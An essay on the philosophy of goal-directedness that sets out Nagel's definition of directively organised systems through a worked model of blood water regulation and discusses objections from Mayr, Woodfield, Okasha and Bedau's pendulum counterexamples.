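# What makes a system goal-directed, and whether the answer depends on the laws of nature we know

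## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A system is goal-directed if people are right to describe its behaviour as aimed at some end state. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992) contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is goal-directed, with a pendulum coming to rest, which is not. Almost everyone readily agrees on both cases, but philosophers and biologists have argued since the 1940s about what makes the description right for the woodpecker and wrong for the pendulum. Ernest Nagel (1901–1985), a philosopher of science at Columbia University, made one of the best-known attempts to answer this question without mentioning minds.

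The difference is hard to state because the pendulum and the woodpecker behave alike in many ways. The pendulum's bob ends up hanging straight down wherever it is released, and it returns there if a gust of wind knocks it aside. The woodpecker also gets to its grub from many starting points, and it tries another trunk when the first is empty. Most writers on the subject also count as goal-directed a torpedo that steers towards a ship, though it isn't alive, and a tadpole's growth into a frog, though the tadpole doesn't want to become one. On their view, then, the difference can't simply be that the woodpecker is alive or wants something.

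Having an end is not enough to make a process goal-directed either. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) complained that philosophers used the Greek word *telos* for both a goal and an endpoint. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, and night ends in day, but neither happens for the sake of its ending. Mayr mentions that the American philosopher Charles Peirce had suggested a separate word, "finious", for natural processes that tend towards a final state. The word never caught on, and it names the difference without explaining it.

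### A cause that has not happened yet

Explanation by ends is called teleology. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, but the idea is much older. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of explanatory factor, which later writers called causes: what a thing is made of, its form, what brought it about, and what it is for. Modern physics kept the third, the "efficient" cause, which comes before its effect or at the same time, and dropped the fourth, the "final" cause.

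Explaining behavior by its goal arouses suspicion because, taken literally, it means that a later event produces an earlier one. A woodpecker hammers at the bark now, and the explanation is a meal a minute in the future. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) quotes Nagel, who called the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition.

Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that explaining something by its end does not imply that the end ever comes about. A knife that never cuts anything is still for cutting. If the cutting never happens, it cannot cause the hammering that makes the knife. So whatever directs the hammering must be present while the hammering goes on, and the problem is to say what it is.

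Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a candidate that an engineer could build. (The paper is sometimes cited as the start of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.) Their candidate is negative feedback: at each moment the object's distance from the goal controls what the object does, and does so in the direction that reduces the distance. Take a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Write G(t) for the bearing of the ship at time t and x(t) for the torpedo's own heading. The rudder responds to the error

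e(t) = G(t) − x(t)

and turns the torpedo so as to shrink it. The error is a fact about time t. The collision that may follow a minute later has no part in producing the turn. Positive feedback has the opposite sign: the part of the output that returns adds to the input signal and does not correct it.

Their classification also excludes clocks, guns and roulette wheels. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend towards any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so attaining a goal isn't part of how the gun itself works. Engineers deliberately design roulette wheels to have no goal. The paper also explains one way a goal-directed machine can fail. If a light-following machine overshoots, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth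 and colleagues compared this with the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder and harder as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. They redefined it as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which is compatible with determinism. This seems to answer the worry about backwards causation, but it is a much weaker account of which things have goals. They wrote that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and conceded that this was vague. They also said that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but almost immediately classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for visual information to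 correct it. Rosenblueth and Wiener soon weakened the distinction between goal-directed things and simple mechanisms as well. In a 1950 paper that Tugby cites, they gave a magnetic compass as an example of a goal-directed thing, though a compass needle settling on north is very similar to a pendulum.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that talk of purpose was superfluous, since ordinary efficient causes already explained everything the torpedo did. Nagel could accept part of this objection, because he thought scientists could in principle restate every claim about goals without mentioning goals, but he thought the original claims were still true.

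### Goals and functions

Biologists talk more readily about functions than about goals, and the two are easily confused. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only something that happens, such as a process or a behaviour, can have a goal. A behaviour's function and goal often coincide. For example, saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates means nearly the same as saying that this is its goal.

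A behavior's goal and its function do not always coincide. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. The function of the movement, he said, is to provide a steady supply of oxygen, whose level varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology, saying the benefit is more likely to be something like escaping predators. Wright's point still holds, because the light guides the movement while the advantage comes from something that merely varies with the light.

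Okasha limits this point. If the behaviour brings about the goal and the goal brings about the benefit, then reaching the goal also helps the animal survive and reproduce, and a biologist could equally call reaching the goal the behaviour's function. Goal and function are clearly distinct only where reaching the goal does not cause the benefit, as with light and predators.

We identify functions and goals by different methods. On the standard theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so finding the function requires evidence about ancestors. Wright's experimenter, by contrast, needs only a tank and some lamps to find the goal of the plankton's movement.

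### The views Nagel compared

Nagel gave the John Dewey Lectures at Columbia in March 1977 and used the first of them to compare three accounts of goal-directedness.

On the intentional view, the model case of goal-directedness is a person who wants something, has it in mind and acts to get it. This avoids backwards causation, because the intention comes before the act. Nagel objected that people also ascribe goals to organisms that cannot have intentions, to parts of organisms and to machines. Andrew Woodfield had tried to meet this difficulty in 1976. He accepted that the core notion of a goal involves wanting, but added a broader notion that covers any process arising from an inner state sufficiently *like* wanting. Nagel replied that if anything inside a tadpole stands for the adult frog, it is presumably some complex portion of its genetic material, and he could find no useful sense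 in which that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks Nagel has a strong case about tadpoles, but leaves open the larger suspicion behind Woodfield's view, that people who ascribe goals to growing embryos are treating them a little as if they were human.

On Mayr's program view, an evolved program guides a goal-directed process, which he called "teleonomic", to an endpoint where it stops. For example, a salmon's homing run ends at its native stream, and a bacterium's movement ends where there is more oxygen. Mayr used "program" to mean mainly instructions in DNA. He called a program "closed" if the genes fix it completely and "open" if experience can add to it. Since the program exists before the process starts, no future event has to cause the process. Mayr held that feedback makes such a process more accurate but does not make it goal-directed.

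Nagel had several objections. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and inherited wiring controls the kick as surely as it controls anything, yet the knee jerk does not seem to be aimed at a goal. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, gives the reason: the reflex lacks persistence, the capacity to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep a system from its end state. Nagel also found the idea of an open program hard to apply in practice. Then there is the clock. Mayr wanted to exclude processes that run to their end automatically, which he called "teleomatic". But a clock runs automatically too, and Mayr wanted to count it in. (Rosenblueth and colleagues, as it happens, had left it out. Intuitions about clocks are not much to build on.)

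Nagel gave most weight to the observation that nobody who judges a process to be goal-directed has looked at its program. People judge salmon, for example, by watching them, without reading their DNA. Since he thought such judgements reliable, he concluded that they must rest on behaviour. Suppes (1980) agreed in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited, and Other Essays*.

Okasha has a good reply to the objection that people can recognise goal-directed processes without knowing about any program. He distinguishes how people recognise that something is goal-directed from what makes it so. People recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew that its atomic number makes it gold. Observers might likewise recognise goal-directed processes by watching them, even if a hidden program makes them goal-directed. Okasha still thinks Mayr's program view fails, because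 gene activity depends so heavily on surroundings that a "program" in the genome is at best a metaphor. He would look instead for an inner state, conscious or not, that represents the goal.

Nagel chose the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, regardless of its history or whether it has a mind. Such a system shows persistence. It also shows plasticity, meaning that it can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different paths. Nagel added a condition about the independence of variables to exclude things like marbles in bowls.

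Nagel and Mayr both assumed that they knew, apart from a few hard cases, which processes were goal-directed, and they tested definitions against that list. Okasha doubts this assumption. The list includes things as different as embryos and engines, and knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people see purposes where there are none, starting in early childhood. Perhaps the items on the list have only one thing in common, which is that they strike human observers in the same way.

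### States, variables and laws

The condition about independence takes some vocabulary, and the pendulum will do to explain most of it. A *variable* is a feature that can take different values. For a pendulum of fixed length the variables that matter are the angle θ between the string and the vertical, and the speed ω at which that angle is changing. The *state* of the system is the set of values its variables have at one moment. Given the state now, the equation

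dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω

fixes how the pendulum moves next, where g is the strength of gravity, L the length of the string and c a number for the friction. The term with sin θ pulls the bob back towards the vertical, and the term with c drains its speed.

An *equilibrium*, in the simplest sense, is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. When θ = 0 and ω = 0, the equation gives no change in either, so the bob hangs still. This equilibrium is stable because the bob comes back after a push. A bob on a stiff rod can in principle also balance upright, but the slightest touch makes it fall. Bedau uses the word more broadly to include steady cycles, such as the endless swing of a pendulum without friction.

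A *law of nature* is a general regularity that scientists take to hold everywhere. Gravitation, for example, acts on the bob, on the moon and on rocks nobody has ever seen. A generalisation is *lawlike* if it has the form and force of a law, so that it supports claims about what would happen in cases that have not occurred. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, for whom treating behaviour as lawlike means trusting that what has held so far will also hold in cases not yet observed. The generalisation that every coin in a certain drawer is copper may be true, but it is not lawlike, because it gives no reason to think that a silver coin would turn to copper if someone dropped it in.

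Some regularities fall between laws of nature and coincidences. In a house with a thermostat, the boiler fires whenever the hall gets too cold. We can use this regularity to infer what would have happened on a colder night, so it has some of the force of a law. But it isn't a law of nature like gravitation, because it holds only because an electrician connected the parts in a certain way, and cutting one wire would end it.

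Nagel's independence condition depends on that difference. It requires that, within limits, the *known* laws of nature allow each relevant variable to take any value at a given moment, whatever values the others have at that moment. But a law can connect two variables without anyone knowing about it. If a system meets the condition today and physicists discover such a law next year, the system is then no longer goal-directed under the definition as worded, although none of its parts has changed. Suppes reports that Nagel did not find this dependence on current knowledge unacceptable, and treated it as an honest admission about the state of science. Someone who takes Okasha's distinction seriously will want to say instead that the physicists only found out what was already true. If a definition of goal-directedness refers to known laws, can a discovery change which systems are goal-directed,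 or only which systems people are entitled to call goal-directed?

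## Water in the blood: Nagel's definition of a goal-directed system

Nagel's standard illustration of his definition is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. As Bedau describes it, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the share of water rises, the kidneys take out more and the muscles release less. If the share falls, both rates change the other way. The kidneys and muscles don't coordinate with each other. Only the water content of the blood directly controls either of them, yet together they keep it near 90 per cent unless something breaks down.

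### Plasticity and persistence

Both features Nagel looked for in behaviour, plasticity and persistence, are easy to see here. Persistence has limits. Tugby's (2024) definition in *The property of goal-directedness* requires a system to compensate only for disturbances within a certain range.

The water system is plastic because it can return the blood to 90 per cent water from a higher or lower level, and because either the kidneys or the muscles may make most of the correction. It is persistent because a second drink, taken while the blood is still recovering from the first, brings a further correction. A system can be plastic without being persistent. For example, trains can reach a terminus from many stations, but they cannot steer around a fallen tree.

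These ideas are older than Nagel's book. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell listed the marks of goal-directed activity in 1945, in a chapter since reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). Action usually continues until the animal reaches the goal and then stops. If one method fails, the animal may try others, or a second process may make up for a weak one. The end state varies less than the way of reaching it. Much of his evidence also came from blood. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells in its bone marrow until their number is normal again, and a rabbit with too many red cells after a transfusion destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the lost blood, the rabbit does neither. The response therefore depends on how far the number of red cells is from normal, not on the bleeding itself.

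Russell concluded that directiveness is a fundamental characteristic of life, that no inorganic system shares it, and that mechanism cannot explain it. The last mark he gives of goal-directed activity is that conditions limit it but do not determine it. Nagel accepted the same kind of observations but rejected the conclusion. He set out to describe systems that are goal-directed even though causes determine every step of their behavior.

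### The definition of 1961

Nagel gave the formal definition in chapter 12 of *The Structure of Science* (1961). In Tugby's reconstruction, there is a system S, its environment E, and a state G that S is in or could come to be in. Nagel required G to be distinctive of S, so not just any passing condition counts. In the example, S consists of the kidneys, the muscles and the blood, and G is a blood water content of about 90 per cent.

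A, B, C and so on are the parts of S whose condition causally affects G. Each has a state variable, written Ax, By, Cz, where the second letter stands for the variable's value at the time. The values may be numbers, such as the rate at which the kidneys remove water, or descriptions, such as "open" and "closed" for a valve. The state of the whole system at a given moment is the list of all these values, (Ax By Cz ...).

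Suppose S is in G at time t₀ and one variable changes. Nagel calls the change a *primary variation* if it would take S out of G when the other variables stayed the same. S is "directively organised", his technical term for goal-directed, if its parts are arranged so that the other variables also change when a primary variation occurs, and as a result S is still in G or returning to it at some later time t₁. The environment can also have a variable, Fw, so both a drink of water and a fault in the kidneys can be sources of variation.

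The last element is the range of primary variations in each part that the other parts can offset. No system can make up for every change, and outside this range the other parts cannot compensate. A wider range makes the system more directively organised. The definition does not specify how the parts compensate, so the kidneys might respond to a hormone, a nerve or some other mechanism.

### A worked example

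A small model shows how these pieces fit together. All its numbers are invented. Let w be the percentage of water in the blood, k the number of percentage points that the kidneys remove in an hour, and m the number that the muscles release. Both organs respond only to w:

k = 2 + 0.25 (w − 90)

m = 2 − 0.25 (w − 90)

After an hour the water content is w + m − k. Let the system count as being in G whenever w lies between 89 and 91. At exactly 90 per cent the kidneys remove 2 points an hour and the muscles release 2, so nothing changes. (Russell's mark that action stops at the goal fits this case only loosely, since both organs go on working and their effects cancel.)

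Suppose the animal drinks enough to push the blood up to 94 per cent.

| Hours after the drink | Water (%) | Kidneys remove | Muscles release | Change in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 92 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 91 | 2.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 2.125 | 1.875 | −0.25 |

The gap halves every hour, so the system is back in G after two hours. It never reaches exactly 90 per cent, but on Bedau's account a goal-directed system only has to swing around its goal or approach it ever more closely. After heavy sweating, the same rules bring the blood up from 86 per cent just as fast. If the kidneys don't respond to the drink and keep removing 2 points an hour, the muscles still return the system to G on their own, but they take five hours. The system therefore shows both forms of plasticity, because it can reach G from different starting points and by different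 paths.

A drink comes from outside. For a primary variation in one of the parts, start at 90 per cent and let the kidneys stick at a rate of 2.2. If the muscles went on releasing 2 points, the blood would lose 0.2 points every hour and drop out of G after five hours. But the muscles release more as the blood gets drier, and the water content levels off at 89.2, inside G. More generally, if the kidneys stick at any rate k, the blood settles at

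90 − 4 (k − 2)

per cent, which lies between 89 and 91 as long as k lies between 1.75 and 2.25. That interval is the range over which the muscles can compensate for the kidneys. If the muscles responded twice as strongly, with 0.5 in place of 0.25, the range would run from 1.5 to 2.5, and the system would be more directively organised in this respect.

Real organs also have limits. Suppose the kidneys can remove at most 3.5 points an hour and the muscles never release less than 0.5, so together they can lower the water content by at most 3 points an hour. If a drip then adds 4 points an hour, the water content rises from 90 to 94 in the first hour, to 96 in the second and to 97 in the third. After that it rises by a point an hour, with both organs at their limits. When the drip is removed, the water content starts to fall. So a disturbance can be too large for the system to correct while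 it lasts and still leave the system's organisation intact.

### Braithwaite's range of conditions

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had given a related account in 1953. He also measured plasticity by a range, in his case the range of conditions under which the end comes about. Tugby, following the philosopher Justin Garson, explains that Braithwaite meant different environmental conditions, not merely different starting places in one environment. For the water system, one would list circumstances such as drinks, hot days and drips of various strengths. The more of them in which the blood returns to about 90 per cent water, the more plastic the system.

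Nagel's definition requires dividing the system into parts, which that list does not, because a primary variation is a change in one part that the other parts compensate for. A sealed box that kept its contents at 90 per cent water could do as well as a mammal on Braithwaite's measure, whatever was inside it. To meet Nagel's definition, the box would need parts that could vary separately. The difference matters for simple systems like a marble in a bowl, which also returns to its resting place under a range of conditions.

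Neither man set a minimum width for the range, and Tugby thinks any particular number would look arbitrary. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, but this doesn't rank all systems in a single order. In the model, the range of the stronger muscles contains the range of the weaker ones, so the two are easy to compare. But a torpedo's range is measured in degrees of heading error, and there is no obvious way to say whether a given number of degrees is more or less than half a point of water an hour.

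Braithwaite's account also relies on a record of success. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that, on such a view, one can ascribe a goal only after observing the conditions in which similar behaviour has led to it before, which is a problem for systems that never reach their goal. Nagel at least sometimes described the water system in terms of what *would* happen. He wrote in 1979 that if there had been more water in the blood, the activity of the kidneys or of the muscles and skin would have changed accordingly. The model's equations support such claims because they give the kidneys' response to blood that is 93 per cent water, even if the blood has never been at that level.

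### Goal language and causal language

Nagel wanted to translate statements about goals into statements about causes and effects. On his definition, "the goal of this system is to keep the blood at about 90 per cent water" means roughly that, for changes within a certain range, the kidneys and muscles alter their rates so that the water content goes back to about 90 per cent. The translation mentions neither a goal nor a designer. Tugby points out that appealing to a designer's intentions would defeat the purpose, since it would explain one notion that involves goals by another. It could also give the wrong goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in 1950 that an engineer might build a weapon that turned out, against his wishes, to be organised to kill innocent people.

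For Nagel, saying that an item has a function in a system presupposes that the system is directed to some goal and that the item's effect contributes to that goal. Fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen, for example, and obtaining oxygen helps keep the fish alive. Explaining functions by goals in this way is not circular, because an investigator can find the goal without knowing what any part is for, by disturbing the system and watching what it restores.

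The philosopher Michael Ruse thought the translation counted too many effects as functions. If long hair on dogs harbours fleas, and dogs are goal-directed towards survival, then Nagel seems to have to say that harbouring fleas is a function of long hair. Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel would say so only if the fleas helped the dog to survive, for instance by giving it some immunity to disease. That reply seems right, though Nagel conceded that a difficulty remained, because any effect that happens to serve some goal will count as a function. Suppes thought Nagel was too pessimistic, since scientists study only a few of a thing's effects.

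Nagel concluded that explanations by ends, though common in biology, do not give it a separate logic. Many biologists and philosophers had argued that biology needs a kind of explanation unknown in physics, because organisms pursue ends. In *The Structure of Science* Nagel distinguished four patterns of explanation, and according to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1994) he thought the deductive pattern supplied the best examples. A deductive explanation derives an event from general laws and the conditions at the time. In the worked example, the two rules and a starting value of 94 imply that the kidneys remove 3 points in the first hour. A biologist may prefer to say that they removed 3 points in order to restore the balance. For Nagel the two explanations differ in emphasis. The deductive one starts from the conditions and derives their effects, while the biologist's starts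 from the outcome and identifies what contributes to it.

Nagel did not conclude that the laws of biology reduce to those of physics. The rules in the model still mention kidneys and muscles, which are not terms of physics. He also accepted that biologists use goal language everywhere and often find it indispensable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), most writers now think such notions cannot be eliminated from the life sciences because of their role in explanation. Nagel's programme is compatible with that view. It required only that everything that makes the use of goal language correct be a matter of cause and effect, and a word can meet that requirement while being indispensable in practice.

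A sick animal is a harder case. Suppose the kidneys in the model stick at 2.4, outside the range. The blood settles at 88.4 per cent, and the muscles bring it back to that level after every drink and every bout of sweating, so it is now plastic and persistent with respect to 88.4. Bedau makes the general objection that if plasticity and persistence were enough, a malfunctioning system would turn out to be directed to the wrong goal, which here would be 88.4 per cent. Nagel could answer that G has to be distinctive of the system, and that 90 per cent is what distinguishes mammals of this kind. But then he would have to say which mammals are the standard ones. If they are the healthy ones, and healthy animals are those whose organs do what they are supposed to do, the translation relies on the idea of a purpose again. He could instead set the standard by what most mammals do, but then a disease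 that became common enough would change the goal.

### Independence in 1961

Nagel's definition also requires the state variables to be suitably independent of one another, but commentators disagree about when he added this requirement. Tugby finds it in Nagel's 1961 book and says that the book discusses the pendulum a page or two after the formal account. Suppes writes that Nagel's 1977 lectures took up a serious problem "that was not discussed in 1961", namely how to have variables that are not linked by known laws of nature.

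Tugby is probably right about the requirement itself. Bedau describes Nagel's final wording as a response to Woodfield's criticism of an earlier position. Woodfield was writing in 1976, before the lectures, so that earlier position must have been in print by then. The two reports may also disagree less than they seem to. Bedau mentions that Nagel presented independence as a routine condition, meant to keep descriptions free of redundancy. For example, listing both the angle of a pendulum's string and the height of its bob records the same fact twice. In 1961 the clause may have been mainly a rule for choosing variables, and Nagel may have given sustained attention to the laws of nature behind it only in 1977.

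The water system easily meets the condition. In the model, k and m always add up to 4 within the organs' limits because of the way each organ responds to the blood, but no law of nature forbids kidneys that remove 3 points an hour alongside muscles that release 3.

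## A marble in a bowl and a pendulum: why Nagel required independent variables

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. It is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from every side and every height. It is also persistent, because a flick on the way down changes its route but not where it ends up. Like the kidneys and muscles, it has limits, since a hard enough flick sends it over the rim.

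A damped pendulum does the same. If its string is one metre long and the friction term c in the pendulum equation is 0.2 per second, a bob pulled 10 degrees to one side and released completes a swing about every two seconds, and the width of the swing halves about every seven. The bob therefore reaches only 5 degrees after seven seconds and 2.5 after fourteen. If a gust then knocks it out to 8 degrees, the swing shrinks from there at the same rate. This is much like the model of the blood, in which the gap between the water content and 90 per cent halved every hour.

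Bedau describes all such systems in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its end state, and restoring forces, which bring it back. A drink of water deflects the blood and the two organs restore it, just as a gust deflects the pendulum's bob and gravity restores it. If plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, the pendulum would have one.

### The equilibrium problem

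Bedau calls this difficulty the equilibrium problem. A definition can't simply exclude every system that settles into equilibrium, because some of them, including the water system, are goal-directed.

Nagel himself admitted, in a passage that Bedau quotes, that without a further condition the label "would apply to well nigh all processes", so that the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". He exaggerated a little. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a thrown ball, which does not return to its path after a gust pushes it aside. But water running downhill, soup cooling to room temperature and a plucked string falling silent would all have goals, so we would learn little about a woodpecker by calling it goal-directed.

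Bedau rejects the proposal that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. He argues that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal. Nagel, in any case, wanted the difference between goal-directed systems and marbles to lie in the systems themselves. As Bedau reconstructs his reasoning, Nagel thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals, and with the independence condition he tried to specify what kind of simplicity matters.

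### Sommerhoff's orthogonal variables

The independence condition comes from Gerd Sommerhoff's book *Analytical Biology* (1950). Suppes mentions in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel used Sommerhoff and Norbert Wiener as examples of the systems approach when he endorsed it in 1961. Nagel adopted Sommerhoff's term "orthogonal" for variables whose values at any given moment are, within limits, independent of one another.

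"Orthogonal" is a word from geometry for lines at right angles, such as the axes of a graph. If each axis represents one variable, each point stands for a pair of values. When the known laws of nature allow every pair within the limits, the allowed points fill a rectangle, and one can move parallel to either axis, changing one variable while the other stays fixed. If a law links the two variables, the allowed points lie on a curve, and a change in one brings a change in the other.

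Ivanova (2007), in *Teleology and Life*, describes Nagel's model as resting on Sommerhoff's "orthogonality of correlated variables". In the worked example, the laws of nature leave the rates of the kidneys and muscles independent, so the possible combinations fill a rectangle on a graph. In a healthy animal, however, the two rates are correlated, and the combinations that occur lie on a line within that rectangle. The system itself keeps the rates on the line, and Sommerhoff and Nagel looked for goal-directedness in this difference between what the laws allow and what happens.

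### Choosing the pendulum's variables

On Nagel's view the pendulum fails the condition because its deflection fixes its restoring force. For a bob of mass m that hangs at an angle θ, the force pulling it back along its arc is

F = −mg sin θ

With a mass of one kilogram, the force is 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees and 3.35 newtons at 20 degrees. The law of gravitation and the geometry of the string allow only one force at each angle, so the pairs (θ, F) lie on a curve. It is hard to say that the force adjusts to the displacement when no other force is possible at that displacement.

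But a pendulum is usually described by its angle θ and angular velocity ω, as the equation of motion requires, rather than by its angle and restoring force. θ and ω are independent. A bob at 10 degrees may be momentarily at rest if someone has just released it there. If it was released from 20 degrees and there is little friction, it passes 10 degrees at about 0.94 metres a second. With a push, it can pass at any other speed, up to the point where it swings over the top or the string goes slack. The possible pairs (θ, ω) fill a rectangle. The equation determines how θ and ω change from any starting pair, but it doesn't rule out any pair.

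(Conservation of energy might seem to tie them. Without friction, the height of the bob and its total energy together determine its speed. But the total energy depends on how hard somebody pushed, and no law settles that.)

So a pendulum meets Nagel's condition if we describe it by angle and velocity, but fails it if we describe it by angle and force. The marble meets the condition even if we describe it by position alone, because its position in the bowl takes two coordinates, and its east-west position doesn't depend on its north-south position.

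Nagel could reply that his 1961 definition assigns state variables to the different *parts* of a system, while angle and velocity both describe the bob. He could add that velocity is the rate at which the angle changes, so nobody could hold the angle still while the velocity varied, but an experimenter could in principle clamp the kidneys and leave the muscles alone. I think this reply is fair as far as it goes, but his condition concerns only what is possible at one moment, and at one moment the bob can have any velocity at any angle.

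The reply also replaces a choice of variables with a choice of parts. Someone could treat the kidneys and muscles as a single part with one variable, the net amount of water it removes from the blood per hour. The blood would behave exactly as before, but the description would no longer contain two organs that could vary independently. So whether a system has enough independent variables seems to depend partly on how finely we divide it.

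Suppes, in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited, and Other Essays*, called the requirement reasonable and spoke of the "relevant variables" that control the process. Much depends on which variables count as relevant. Bedau similarly complains that Nagel is clear about what it is for two variables to be independent but not about which variables have to be, and so goes through the candidates one by one.

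### Bedau's pendulums

On the most literal reading, Nagel required at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes a marble in a bowl and an ideal pendulum, though that is true only if one leaves out velocities and extra coordinates. He objects that it lets in pendulums that are only slightly less ideal. In his *rubber pendulum*, the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, because a stretched rubber band shortens as it warms. His *balloon pendulum* hangs under a balloon that drifts up and down with the air pressure, so the pull of gravity on the bob also varies slightly (it is about 0.3 per cent weaker ten kilometres up). Temperature and pressure cannot be worked out from gravity, so each pendulum has two independent governing variables. Each still comes to rest hanging straight down, and neither seems any more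 goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

Air resistance varies and strings stretch, so most real pendulums meet Nagel's requirement of independent variables, as does a marble in a bowl floating on a pond. If the requirement excludes only ideal systems, almost every real system satisfies it.

A defender of Nagel will answer that the temperature of a rubber band does not help bring the bob back. Gravity alone does that, whereas in the blood the kidneys and the muscles both help. So perhaps a goal-directed system needs two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau then puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob. Two independent forces, gravity and magnetism, now pull the bob towards its lowest point, but the pendulum still does not seem to have a goal.

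The defender can reply that, for a given bob and magnet, the angle fixes both pulls, so each has only one possible value at any moment. But the water content of the blood fixes the rates of both organs in the same way. If the kidneys and muscles count as independent because they could have been different, gravity and the magnet should count too, since somebody could have used a stronger magnet.

Requiring the two restoring forces to coordinate with each other would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism don't. But it would also exclude the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles don't coordinate with each other either. This alone is a serious problem, since the blood was Nagel's own standard example. Bedau adds that some complicated equilibrium systems have coordinated restoring forces without being goal-directed, which he argues elsewhere.

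What Nagel wrote about the pendulum suggests something different, that the deflecting variables have to be independent of the restoring variables. This reading excludes every pendulum so far, because the laws of nature fix the pull on the bob once somebody has specified its position and all the other factors. (Bedau puts the point by saying that the two sets of forces balance, which is loose, since a bob that is speeding up on its way down has a net force on it.)

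Woodfield had already seen the problem with this condition: persistence is itself a dependable link between deflection and restoration. In the worked example, blood that is 4 points too wet always loses 2 points in the next hour, and the system would regulate poorly if the blood sometimes lost 5 and sometimes gained 1. A system in which restoration really varied independently of deflection would not reliably return to any state. Taken literally, the condition excludes nearly every goal-directed system along with the pendulum. Nagel responded by making an exception for any link that the system's own arrangement produces. This revision is best tested on his example of a steam-engine governor.

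The remaining candidate Bedau considers drops the independence requirement. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposed in 1980 that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble, whose displacement acts directly on its return, but not the woodpecker, whose response to an empty tree runs through eyes, nerves and muscles. Bedau objects by describing a pendulum that he thinks has no goal, however complicated its causal connections. It has a steel bob on a rubber band and hangs from a balloon above an electromagnet. He hangs it from the bob of a second pendulum and puts the whole apparatus in a chamber without gravity. A waterfall far outside powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

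In Bedau's monster, the waterfall and the traffic affect how strongly the bob is pulled back, but the pull is still a magnet's direct effect on a piece of steel. The example therefore doesn't refute the idea that goal-directedness depends on an indirect connection between the bob's displacement and the pull. Suppose instead that a camera records the bob's position, a computer calculates its distance from the vertical, and the result switches on magnets that pull it back. Many people would say that this apparatus has a goal, since it works much as a target-seeking torpedo does. But the same connection could run through forty levers and pulleys, and adding levers doesn't seem to add a goal. So indirectness alone is not what makes a system goal-directed.

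Bedau draws a general conclusion from these failures. The proposed conditions all concern how many variables a system has or how complicated its connections are, while the difference between having a goal and not having one seems to him a difference in kind. He concludes that the internal causal workings of a system do not determine whether it is goal-directed. This is a good deal stronger than his examples support. They show that several particular conditions fail, and a list of failures is compatible with a better condition that nobody has yet written down. (He says he has a general argument against all such conditions in another paper.)

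### Value and the marble organ

Bedau himself argues that a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. By contrast, a woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker, and the regulation of a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau tests whether benefit matters to goal-directedness by adding a benefit while keeping the marble's motion the same. In one example, a creature has a marble-and-bowl structure in its body that serves as an organ of balance. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom, and keeping its balance is good for it. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. Bedau says that in both cases the marble now has a function and is at least part of a goal-directed system, though it moves just as it did before. He concludes that the benefit makes at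 least part of the difference.

For Bedau, one thing is good for another only if the second has interests of its own, those interests don't depend on what some third party values, and the first promotes or forms part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but water isn't good for it because a whirlpool has no interests. Bedau claims only that value is necessary for goal-directedness, and he softens even that in a note, where he says it is enough if an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

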